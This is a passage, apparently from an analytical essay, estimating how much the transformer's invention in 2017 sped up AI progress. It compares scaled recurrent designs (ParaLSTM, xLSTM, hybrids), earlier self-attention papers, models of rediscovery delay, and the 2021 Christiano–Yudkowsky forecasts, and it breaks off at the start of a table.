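The merged step also multiplies the old memory by one number and adds another, so the computer can merge it with its neighbour in the same way. If every f is 0.5, the inputs u are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the memory starts at zero, working step by step gives 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. A parallel computer can merge the first two steps into "multiply by 0.25 and add 2.5" and, at the same time, merge the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 5.5". Combining the results gives 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125.

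This method, called a parallel scan, calculates the memory at every position of a 1,000-token text in about ten rounds, because each round doubles the number of steps merged. It dates from the 1980s, and Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, made it widely known in language modelling.

The method fails for an ordinary LSTM because the gates depend on the previous output through nonlinear functions, so two steps don't merge into one of the same kind. A linear recurrence avoids this, but it can be less capable. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, tested single-layer networks on whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Mamba2, which is linear, got 51% right and a transformer 53%, both close to guessing. Networks with nonlinear LSTM-type or GRU-type layers got every answer right. (The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.)

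### LSTM-type models with seven billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues found a way to train these nonlinear networks in parallel too, using Newton's method, a standard technique for solving equations. The computer first guesses the memory at every position, calculating each guess as if the previous memory were zero. Near each guess, it replaces the nonlinear update with a straight-line approximation. These approximations form a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve, and the solution becomes the next guess.

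Three repetitions were enough in their models, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs three scans of about ten rounds each instead of 1,000 steps. Backpropagation needs only one scan because it is already linear. Their code ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation.

Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the LSTM to make this computationally practical. In an ordinary LSTM, every entry of the previous output can affect every entry of the new memory. Merging two steps therefore requires multiplying two large matrices, which takes about 70 billion multiplications for 4,096 entries. In their version, each entry depends only on its own past, so a merge needs a few multiplications per entry. They rely on feed-forward networks between the recurrent layers to mix the entries.

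Mishra and colleagues object that this restriction substantially reduces what the recurrent layer can compute. They also point out that nobody can know in advance how many repetitions a new design will need, and that working step by step may sometimes be faster.

Danieli and colleagues trained their LSTM-type model, ParaLSTM, alongside transformers on the same text, with 2,048-token sequences and about 20 training tokens per parameter for the largest models:

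| Parameters | ParaLSTM perplexity | Transformer perplexity | ParaLSTM's time per training step, relative to the transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 million | 18.40 | 17.00 | 1.43 |
| 1 billion | 13.11 | 12.90 | 1.50 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.87 | 10.97 | 1.50 |
| 7 billion | 9.16 | 9.55 | 1.38 |

ParaLSTM's perplexity went from 8% worse than the transformer's to 4% better as the models grew. The largest ParaLSTM used about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, a little under half the budget that Gundlach and colleagues chose to represent 2023. Their fits for plain LSTMs predict a gap of several hundredfold or more at that scale, but ParaLSTM's perplexity was no worse than the transformer's for the same amount of training.

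The 4% difference is too small to establish that ParaLSTM is better. Danieli and colleagues tried only three values each for the learning rate and weight decay (which keeps parameters small), and their baselines trained less smoothly than the recurrent models. Results on other tests were mixed, with ParaLSTM doing better on science questions and the transformer on working out what a pronoun refers to.

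ParaLSTM is also far from the LSTM of 2017. Its designers took a modern transformer and replaced the attention with simplified LSTM cells. They also added two components from Mamba, including a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, which the transformer they compared it with did not have. ParaLSTM's results suggest that LSTM-type recurrence can work at this scale inside a design borrowed mostly from transformers.

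### The xLSTM scaling curves

The xLSTM results cover more scales. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares 380 training runs of a redesigned LSTM with 292 of a transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2. The models range from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and their training compute ranges from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. The results show no sign of a limit to scaling this kind of recurrence within this range, which extends to more than six times the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023.

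These models use a linear cell with a matrix memory, so they are closer to Gated DeltaNet than to the classic LSTM. They also alternate recurrent layers with feed-forward networks, much as transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward networks.

Some features of the comparison may favour xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe developed for an earlier xLSTM model. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention needs a lot of compute, and xLSTM's advantage grew with sequence length. Several of the researchers, including Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The study measured only loss and speed, so it can't show whether xLSTM recalls details from long texts as well as a transformer does.

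### Training a recurrent network with a transformer teacher

Parallel scans speed up the calculation, but the training signal can still fade or grow out of control as it passes back through many steps. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (Kumar and Isola, 2026) avoids this by training the network on one step at a time.

To train a recurrent network on many steps at once, researchers first need to know what its memory should contain at each step. A transformer encoder compresses part of a text into a memory of fixed size, and a decoder uses this memory to predict what follows, so the encoder learns to keep what is useful for prediction. The recurrent network then learns to turn the memory at one position and the next token into the encoder's memory at the next position. Each step is a separate training example, so the computer can process them in parallel.

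When the recurrent network runs by itself, it relies on its own imperfect memories, and its errors accumulate. Kumar and Isola correct this with a shorter second training phase that does run step by step. The combined method beat standard training in all their tests of memory and other skills on artificial data. On a collection of simple stories, it needed about as much text as standard training but generally less sequential computation.

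The experiments were small, with each run limited to one day on a single graphics processor. The method worked with LSTM-type gates but could not train ordinary stacked LSTMs, because the encoder's memory didn't fit their layered structure. The results are also weak evidence about a world without transformers, because the method needs a transformer as the teacher.

### Hybrids with a few attention layers

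Hybrid models are the closest modern relatives of the LSTM with soft attention. Merrill and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they trained transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on the same text with the same settings, at seven sizes and five amounts of data. The next table gives the models' average scores on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

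| Design | Layers with attention | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 100% | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 25% | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.669 |
| Mamba2 | 0% | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Mamba2 hybrid | 25% | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.698 |

The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet did best at the largest size. Hybrids with attention in half or an eighth of their layers also beat the transformer at that size, so the proportion of attention layers mattered little. The type of recurrence mattered more, since the Mamba2 hybrid fell behind the transformer at one billion parameters.

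Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to the average loss on ordinary text. They found no statistically clear difference in scaling exponents between the designs, but the hybrid learned more from each token. They project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as much text as the hybrid to reach the same loss at one billion parameters, and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion.

It is uncertain whether the saving grows with scale. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's loss is projected to be 0.04 lower, but the 95% interval includes zero. In the table, the hybrid's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.013 as the models grow. Gated DeltaNet layers also add parameters that the nominal sizes don't count, so some of the lead may come from the hybrid being larger.

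A larger test is consistent with the projections. Olmo 3 is an open transformer with seven billion parameters, and three-quarters of its layers attend only to recent tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to six trillion tokens with nearly the same settings. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer.

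After this first stage of training, Olmo Hybrid was better than the baseline at mathematics but worse at code. After a second stage, it was slightly ahead on both. On a test of finding and using information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against the baseline's 70.9 when both models used the same method to extend their context. However, each design was trained only once, and the baseline did not use full attention in every layer. A transformer that did might have done better on long texts.

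Step-by-step training can also be practical if only part of the model needs it. Mishra and colleagues designed a nonlinear recurrent layer that has a matrix memory but still has to process tokens in order. In a mixture-of-experts hybrid with seven billion parameters, it gave a perplexity 0.4–0.5 points lower than Gated DeltaNet, with a memory one-third the size. Using it for just one of the recurrent layers gave similar gains in accuracy and barely slowed training. This experiment compares types of recurrence inside hybrids, so it doesn't show how much better the hybrids are than a pure transformer.

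Developers have started to use hybrids in much larger models. Kimi Linear, for example, has 48 billion parameters and uses attention in a quarter of its layers. Such models show that hybrids are practical, but their training data and methods differ, so it is hard to tell how much the hybrid design contributes to their performance.

### Where purely recurrent models still lose

Purely recurrent models still have trouble retrieving specific details. In one test by Merrill and colleagues, a model reads a list of zeros and ones and has to report the digit at a given position. Gated DeltaNet, a purely recurrent model, was right 83% of the time on lists of 64 digits and 68% of the time on lists of 128. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The transformer was nearly perfect, and the hybrid model made no errors.

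More realistic tests show the same weakness. Mishra and colleagues found that nonlinear recurrent networks with a vector memory, the type closest to LSTMs, scored about 20 points below Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet at retrieving information from real documents, and those two scored below transformers. Kumar and Isola's recurrent networks also failed to recall which value belonged to which key, even though their training method removes the long path for the training signal. This suggests that memory size is a problem in itself.

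A good average loss can hide this weakness, because most words in a text are predictable without looking up a distant detail. This is an important qualification to the xLSTM results. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, has about as many parameters as Olmo 3 and trained on about as many tokens, but it scores 34 in mathematics and 15 in code, compared with 55 and 31 for Olmo 3. The training data differed, so the recurrent design may explain only part of this gap.

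Transformers are worse than some recurrent models at tracking repeated changes. When a short program repeatedly swapped the values of five variables, transformers soon lost track of the values as the number of swaps grew, while Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, tracked them almost perfectly. When a task required both tracking changes and looking up a detail, only the hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet remained reliable. These results support combining recurrence with attention more strongly than using recurrence alone.

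### What these models imply about a world without transformers

These results count against Branwen's suggestion that recurrent networks gain little beyond 100 million parameters, at least as a claim about recurrence in general. Some recurrent models do scale, but that doesn't mean researchers would have found them by 2020.

Some of the necessary ideas were available by 2017. The parallel scan was about 30 years old, and researchers had already built recurrent layers with linear gates that could run largely in parallel. The simplified recurrent unit that Lei later combined with attention used a restriction similar to ParaLSTM's. A team could also have dealt with the memory problem by adding soft attention to these recurrent layers.

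But the models that succeeded at large scale also drew on years of transformer research. Mishra and colleagues describe how a 2020 modification of self-attention led to recurrent layers with a matrix memory. ParaLSTM and xLSTM follow the transformer in alternating between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately. Their developers could also use what others had learned about balancing model size against training data. ParaLSTM, which appeared in 2025, used much faster chips than those of 2017 and needed specialized code to run efficiently on them.

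The late dates may still exaggerate how hard the problem was, because any new recurrent design had to compete with a transformer that many teams had already improved. Without the transformer, it would only have had to beat the LSTM. But much of the later interest in recurrence arose because attention uses so many computing resources on long texts, and researchers who had never scaled up a transformer would have had less reason to look for that solution.

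## Estimating how long the transformer would have been delayed

Recurrent networks eventually scaled, but only with techniques from years of transformer research, so we can't infer from their success what 2018 or 2020 would have looked like without the transformer. To estimate how much difference the transformer made, we first choose an alternative world to compare with ours. We then look at how close other researchers were to the same design, convert its efficiency gain into years of ordinary progress, and combine that with the likely wait for somebody else to find it. Finally, we ask how the wait would have affected investment and research. Nobody can observe the wait, so the later steps use invented numbers to find out which assumptions matter most.

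### Choosing the alternative world

Christiano asked Branwen which world the argument was about and suggested two possibilities. His own remarks point to a third, which comes first in this table.

| Alternative world | What researchers have in mid-2017 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 paper is missing, but attention research continues | Soft attention and early forms of self-attention | How soon another team combines the parts |
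| Researchers overlook self-attention for years | LSTMs and convolutional networks with soft attention | How far these designs can improve |
| Soft attention never catches on after 2014 | LSTMs without attention | How soon anyone takes up attention at all |

Christiano's objections fit the first world best, because he started from the LSTMs with soft attention in use in 2017 and expected research to continue. Branwen never chose between the options, but a history in which recurrent networks stay below 100 million parameters and nothing replaces them requires something like the second world to last indefinitely.

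In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that the few people who had worked on protein folding before DeepMind would not have thought of the approach behind its AlphaFold 2 system. He also doubted that the field pays many people to search for new ideas when safer projects are available. He didn't describe a history without the transformer either, but both remarks suggest that he would expect a long delay.

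The size of the gap also depends on which world we choose. In translation, Google's LSTM system with soft attention needed about nine times as much compute as the transformer, while a 2014 system without soft attention needed about 61 times as much, so the third world starts much further behind. The first world is the best starting point because it changes only one event.

### Attention within a sentence before 2017

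The second world is harder to justify than it looks, because several groups were already applying attention within a single sentence.

Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, gave an LSTM a separate memory slot for every word. At each step, their network weights the earlier words by their relevance to the current one, then uses the weighted average of their stored vectors in place of the previous step's output and memory. On Penn Treebank, this lowered an LSTM's perplexity from 115 to 108 with one layer and from 115 to 102 with three layers.

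All these networks had only 300 units, and the record was already 73.4, so anyone who followed the benchmark's records had little reason to notice the idea. The network still had to process text one word at a time, because each set of scores depended on the previous average.

Five months later, a group at Google removed the recurrence. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence mentions "thunder and lightning", for example, a system can reject "It is sunny outside" by matching that phrase with "sunny". The model uses soft attention to match words between the sentences, compares each word with its match in a small feed-forward network, and adds up the results.

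An optional first step applies attention within each sentence. The score between words i and j of the same sentence is

fᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)ᵀF(aⱼ) + dᵢ₋ⱼ

where a is a word's vector, F is a small feed-forward network, and d is a learned number that depends on the distance between the words. A softmax turns the scores into weights. This is already close to the transformer's self-attention, with dot products, some information about position and no recurrence.

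| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheng's LSTM with attention | 86.3% | 3.4 million |
| Parikh's model without attention inside sentences | 86.3% | 382,000 |
| Parikh's model with it | 86.8% | 582,000 |

The model matched the best LSTM with about a ninth of the parameters, and it could process all the words of a sentence at once. But it had only one layer of self-attention, and it sorted sentence pairs into three classes, which is much easier than writing a translation. It also made little use of word order. For example, both versions wrongly concluded that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" follows from a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it.

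*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the transformer's multiple heads. An LSTM reads a sentence in both directions, and a small network computes several sets of weights over the LSTM's outputs. Each set produces its own summary of the sentence, and an extra term in the loss discourages the sets from overlapping. This system reached 64.2% accuracy on Yelp reviews, compared with 62.0% for an LSTM that kept only the largest value of each output entry across the sentence.

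Lin and colleagues, at IBM and the University of Montreal, suspected that carrying a sentence's meaning through every step of a recurrent network was hard and unnecessary, but they kept the recurrent network. They noted that another team had proposed the same attention mechanism for question answering at about the same time.

These groups were not all independent. Parikh and colleagues took the idea of attention within a sentence from Cheng and colleagues, and one of Parikh's coauthors, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped invent the transformer. Parikh's paper therefore belongs partly to the transformer's early history, which makes it weaker evidence of what would have happened if Google's project had failed.

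### Translation without recurrence

A group at Facebook tried a different approach to the same problem. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and Grangier, 2016) replaced the recurrent encoder of a translation system with a convolutional one but kept a recurrent decoder. The new system translated more than twice as fast on CPUs as a strong LSTM system and was at least as accurate.

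In May 2017, one month before the transformer paper, Gehring, Auli and colleagues replaced the decoder as well in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Their system, ConvS2S, was one of those that the transformer beat. It adds a position vector to each word's vector, uses residual connections around its layers, and computes attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer with dot products. During training, it can process all positions in parallel.

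ConvS2S differs from the transformer mainly in how information moves within a sentence. A convolution that covers five words at a time needs six layers to cover 25 words, while self-attention connects any two words in one layer. Replacing the convolutions in ConvS2S with the kind of attention that Parikh and colleagues used would have produced most of a transformer.

| | Cheng, January 2016 | Parikh, June 2016 | Lin, March 2017 | ConvS2S, May 2017 | Transformer, June 2017 |
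|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within a sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All positions in parallel | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several sets of weights per layer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explicit position information | No | Distances only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deep stack with residual connections | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Other researchers were trying to reduce or remove recurrence. Gehring and colleagues mention a 2016 translation model that used neither recurrence nor attention, and another that put light recurrent operations between convolutional layers. Neither model had beaten the best systems on large benchmarks.

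The table makes the transformer look more obvious than it was, because it includes only the parts that turned out to matter, while researchers in 2017 had many other ideas to combine. Still, every row has a "yes" from before June 2017, and the work came from at least three organizations besides Google. History would have to change by much more than the loss of one paper for all of them to overlook self-attention for many years.

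### What the inventors remember

The transformer's inventors have described both how common the idea was and how easily the project could have failed. In an interview reprinted in *While Google Slept* (2024), Uszkoreit rejected the story that one paper started everything. He said his team had worked on attention for years and many others were working on it too. Noam Shazeer, another inventor, recalls in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he heard colleagues in the hallway propose replacing LSTMs with attention.

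But the idea was slow to win support. Uszkoreit has said that he began thinking about self-attention around 2014. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors preferred to apply the method in Google's products, and he had to look for others to try it on harder tasks. His father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical, and so were some colleagues.

According to Uszkoreit, the first version of the translator only matched the best alternatives. Then Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project, joined the team and rewrote the code, and the results improved sharply. Uszkoreit thinks mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced people, before they show any promise.

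The inventors gave these accounts after the transformer had succeeded, so they may exaggerate both the early resistance and the role of luck. If the accounts are roughly right, rediscovery required someone to try a network built from self-attention and someone to make it work well enough to convince others. The 2016 papers suggest that the first step would have come soon. The second could have taken longer, because a team whose first attempt only matched an LSTM might have given up on the idea.

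Recurrent networks were also still the normal choice. In *Transformer*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) placed them at the core of the leading approaches to language modelling, translation and question answering. He also described the new design as a much better fit for modern hardware, and that advantage gave other laboratories the same reason to look for a parallel design.

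### Simultaneous invention

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that inventions become likely once a culture has the necessary parts. In the 1960s, Robert Merton went further and proposed that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries look like exceptions because other researchers abandoned their work when somebody else published first.

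Merton's point applies to the transformer. After the design was published in June 2017, a team with a similar, half-finished network had good reason to drop it and use the published one. The lack of a second, independent transformer is therefore weak evidence that nobody else was close to building one.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance can explain much of the pattern. He compared the numbers of double, triple and larger multiple discoveries with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many successes to expect when many people each have a small, independent chance. If each discovery has an average of one discoverer within some period, then 37% of discoveries will have none, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. More than half of the discoveries that anyone makes will therefore have a single discoverer, even though all of them were equally easy to find.

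It is difficult to apply this research to one invention. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had, so we can't use them to estimate the share of inventions that others would soon have made. The lists also depend on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. The attention mechanism that Lin and colleagues and another team both proposed is a clear match, but it is harder to say whether a convolutional translator with one self-attention layer would count as a transformer. For this estimate, we would count it if it performed similarly.

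Most importantly, we can't use a high rate of multiple discovery to estimate how long the transformer would have been delayed, because two teams can make the same discovery a month or a decade apart.

### Converting the gain into years

The next step is to work out how long older methods would have taken to make up the transformer's advantage. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, a compute-equivalent gain of G is worth

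log₂(G) × h / 12 years

At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, their estimated gain of 7.2 is 2.8 halvings, or about 1.9 years.

This conversion is partly circular because the eight-month rate comes from a period that includes the transformer's own contribution. Without the transformer, progress would have been slower, and the same gain would have taken more years.

We can roughly estimate the error by removing the transformer's contribution from the rate. Nine years of progress at eight months per halving gives 13.5 halvings. If the transformer supplied 2.8 of them, other methods supplied 10.7, or one every 10.1 months. At that rate, the 7.2-fold gain would take 2.4 years. The table also covers both ends of Ho and colleagues' interval, 3.3 and about 46.

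| Gain | Years at eight months per halving | Years with the transformer taken out of the rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 46 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

The correction grows quickly with the gain, because a larger gain means both a bigger gap and slower progress from everything else. It is extreme in the calculation with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where Forethought put the total improvement from 2017 to 2025 at 155-fold, or one doubling every 13 months. If all the later improvements together account for a factor of 2.6, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used for methods that help equally at every scale, then replacing LSTMs accounts for a factor of about 60. Making up that factor would take six and a half years at 13 months per doubling, but 34 years at the rate of the later improvements alone, which take almost six years per doubling.

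Using a rate from before 2017 would avoid the circularity. The translation systems of 2014 and 2016 imply a halving time of about 8.7 months, which is close to the usual figure, but an estimate from only two systems is very uncertain.

Even if we knew the rate exactly, we could only use it to calculate how long it would take to close the gap without the transformer. That time could be much longer than the actual delay. With no transformer to work on, researchers would have put more effort into other designs, and someone would probably have found the transformer long before 34 years had passed.

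### Adding the chance of rediscovery

Suppose the transformer is worth g years of ordinary progress, and another team finds it D years after 2017. Older methods would match the transformer's 2017 results after g years, and the rediscovered design would do so after D years, so the delay is the smaller of g and D. If g is 1.9 years, rediscovery after one year means a delay of one year, and rediscovery after five years means a delay of 1.9 years.

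We don't know D, but we can see what follows from different chances of rediscovery. If the chance is p in every year, the probability that nobody has found the design after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. The average wait is 4.5 years if p is 20%, 1.4 years if it is 50%, and 0.6 years if it is 80%. The average delay to the 2017 results is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵍ) / (−ln(1 − p))

These are illustrations, not estimates of the true chances:

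| Gap in years of ordinary progress | 20% chance a year | 50% chance a year | 80% chance a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Older methods never catch up | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The size of the gap matters a great deal if rediscovery is unlikely, but hardly at all if it is likely. With an 80% chance of rediscovery each year, the average delay is about seven months even if LSTMs had reached a hard ceiling. Much of the 2021 argument was about the gap, which is a secondary question for anyone who thinks other teams were close.

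As the last row shows, Branwen's position requires a yearly chance of discovery below 7%, which gives at least even odds that nobody finds the transformer within ten years. It also requires older methods to stall for that whole time. A chance that low is hard to reconcile with 2016 and 2017, when groups at four organizations had major parts of the design. But 80% seems too high, since Uszkoreit needed about three years to get from the idea to a convincing result. About 50% seems reasonable for the first alternative world, which would make the average delay to the 2017 results roughly one year. In the second world, where nobody considers self-attention for, say, five years, the delay equals the whole gap of one to four years, or at least five years if LSTMs had a ceiling.

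The delay to later results could be shorter or longer. In the simplest version of the model, other research continues as before, and the field catches up completely as soon as somebody finds the transformer. If the gap is 1.9 years and somebody finds the transformer three years late, the results of 2017 arrive 1.9 years late, those of 2019 arrive one year late, and those of 2020 arrive on time.

Catching up would probably take longer than that. The first transformer record on WikiText-103 came 15 months after the 2017 paper, and researchers then spent years learning how to train large transformers. If each step depended on the one before, a late start would delay every later step.

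On the other hand, if the paper had come later, a company in a greater hurry could have made up the lost time by turning it into products faster. Uszkoreit has said that Google could probably have had a model like GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5 by 2019 or 2020, while OpenAI released them in 2020 and 2022. According to *While Google Slept*, his reaction to ChatGPT was that it could have happened sooner.

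### Weaker results and less investment

In the model so far, spending on compute grows equally fast with or without the transformer. Branwen thought spending would have grown more slowly without it, because a recurrent GPT-3 would have failed and other companies would then not have built the large models that followed, such as Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models WuDao and PanGu-α.

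Christiano's description of the industry gives this some support. He said in 2021 that no deep learning lab was close to paying for itself, so hope of future success was driving investment. Disappointing results would have weakened that hope.

Slower growth in training budgets could delay progress as much as losing the transformer's design. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year with the transformer but only double without it, then after three years they would be 43 times their starting level with it and eight times without it. At the slower pace, reaching 43 times would take another 2.4 years. That is longer than the 1.9-year delay from losing the transformer's efficiency gain, and the two delays would partly add up.

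The growth rates in this example are assumptions, and investment may have depended less on the transformer than they imply. Neural networks were already succeeding at image recognition and translation, so companies had other reasons to buy chips. A better design didn't guarantee investment either. Around the time of the 2017 paper, Shazeer proposed that Google replace its search index with a huge transformer, and even Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, thought the idea was ridiculous. OpenAI moved faster after its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that Alec Radford work on transformers. So few people made these decisions that the response to a late transformer would also have been hard to predict.

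### A late transformer would be easier to notice

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs appears to grow with compute, so rediscovery would have become more likely over time. Forethought argues that a larger advantage is easier to notice, because even a poorly tuned version of the new design can beat a carefully tuned older one. In its example, a researcher who built a very bad transformer in 2026 might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and could hardly miss the improvement. More researchers would also have enough compute to test a new design. Forethought therefore doubts that the transformer could have stayed undiscovered for very long.

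Suppose the gain is 9 in 2017, as in the translation comparison with GNMT, and grows at the rate that the scaling experiments imply for plain LSTMs. The table shows the gain at the moment of discovery for two rates of growth in training budgets.

| Years of delay | Budgets grow 3.5-fold a year | Budgets double each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 | 102 | 35 |

A team's first attempt could be so poor that it needs ten times as much compute as a good transformer. In 2017, that attempt would perform slightly worse than the LSTM, and the team might give up. This resembles Uszkoreit's account of the translator before Shazeer rewrote it. Five years later, with fast-growing budgets, the same poor attempt would be about ten times as efficient as the LSTM.

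The yearly chance of rediscovery would then rise. With a constant chance of 20%, the probability that nobody finds the transformer within five years is 33%. If the chance starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points each year, that probability falls to 7%.

This argument has two weak points. First, researchers usually test new designs on small models, where the gain is smallest, and the larger gain at scale doesn't help if nobody tries the design there. Second, the gain would grow more slowly if recurrent networks had improved in the meantime, as LSTMs with attention and later recurrent models suggest they could have. The gap would also have widened less if LSTMs had stalled so badly that companies stopped increasing their budgets, which is why the last column of the table grows more slowly.

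The same calculation implies that a later discovery would have caused a larger jump, as Branwen argued in 2021. In the table, a five-year delay increases the improvement from 9 times to 35 or 102 times. The break around 2017 may look small partly because the transformer arrived early, when nobody was yet training very large language models.

If weak results had held budgets down, the jump on the day of discovery would have been smaller. Companies could then have raised their spending quickly from a low base, and progress would have sped up over the next few years.

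## Using the transformer as a precedent in forecasts

The transformer shows that a small team can make a crowded field several times more efficient with one design, and that much of the benefit can come later, as budgets grow. It doesn't show how often this happens. Christiano and Yudkowsky made different predictions about that in 2021, and researchers have since measured enough later innovations to check both.

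### What the two men predicted

Christiano expected single ideas to yield smaller gains as a field grows. He defined a single idea as one that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. He wanted to measure its gain in training compute, relative to what competitors could do at the same time, on a task people already cared about. He guessed that such gains were already below tenfold in machine translation and falling, and would be below twofold for tasks on which AI could transform the economy. He said that within a few years even a fourfold gain from a clever innovation would be very surprising.

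He allowed that a group that is large compared with all earlier efforts on a problem can make giant improvements, and that progress can still jump in a neglected field such as protein folding.

Yudkowsky thought many more ideas as important as the transformer remained to be found, but he doubted that many researchers were looking for them, so his view allowed for such advances but didn't imply when they would come. He also predicted that larger versions of GPT would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

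The two predictions are hard to score against each other because Yudkowsky's view allows long periods of ordinary scaling and Christiano's allows an occasional surprise. They also leave open how to credit an idea that is only slightly better at first but cuts compute by a factor of four or ten a couple of years later, once other inventions have made it work properly. Yudkowsky raised this case and suspected that Christiano would credit the other inventions. The transformer's gain grew this way, so the choice of what to credit affects how we count its successors.

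### Small gains from changes to the transformer

Developers have changed many parts of the transformer since 2018, but the combined effect on training efficiency seems small. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that these changes have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 to five other changes together, and perhaps two to tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. The total excludes better data and the methods that made long contexts practical. Byrnes has no experience training language models and presents the figures as rough impressions.

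Patel and Han ran an experiment on this question in September 2026. They collected published recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the open model OLMo 2 in 2025, and a matching series of public text collections. The oldest collection contains web pages that Reddit users linked to, while the newest draws on far more of the web and uses much more sophisticated filtering. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of recipes and data, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

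At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, the newest recipe and data made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. The two gains don't simply multiply, since that would have made training 44 times more efficient.

Six years of published improvements to model recipes therefore produced a 3.7-fold gain, slightly less than the fourfold improvement that Christiano said would surprise him if it came from a single idea. The 3.7 doesn't include the gain from the transformer itself, because the starting point was already a transformer.

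Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They think this work mainly made larger budgets usable, for example by keeping big training runs stable and reducing the memory that attention needs. Small models can't show this benefit. They may also make clean data look more valuable than it is, because they have little capacity to spare for messy text. The largest budget in the experiment was about a thousandth of the budget Gundlach and colleagues chose to represent 2023.

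The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. A varied collection that included scientific papers, computer code and patents did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages, probably because the test questions resemble ordinary web text. Patel and Han also did limited tuning and could not test methods that companies keep secret.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed almost the same experiment and expected data to account for most of the gains. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that uses nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The main difference is that Qwen3's developers used more data and aimed it at the skills that benchmarks test. AI companies also pay experts to write questions, answers and worked reasoning, and two suppliers of such data each have about $1 billion in revenue. This resembles the progress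 Christiano described, in which many people spend a lot of money on steady improvement.

Anson Ho considered a wider range of evidence in a review for Epoch AI. He guessed that better software, including better data, reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year (with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times). At that rate, efficiency would have improved roughly a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found this hard to explain by changes in model design, because the two designs are too similar. He attributed much of the gain to better data and to improvements whose benefits grow with scale, but was not sure these were enough to explain it.

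Training a small model to imitate a larger one can produce a large gain by itself. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

### Later ideas that could match the transformer

Gains can be small on average and still include an occasional large one. The next table classifies the main candidates in the terms Christiano and Yudkowsky used in 2021, but the classifications are not theirs.

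| Innovation | Estimated compute saving | Christiano's terms | Yudkowsky's terms |
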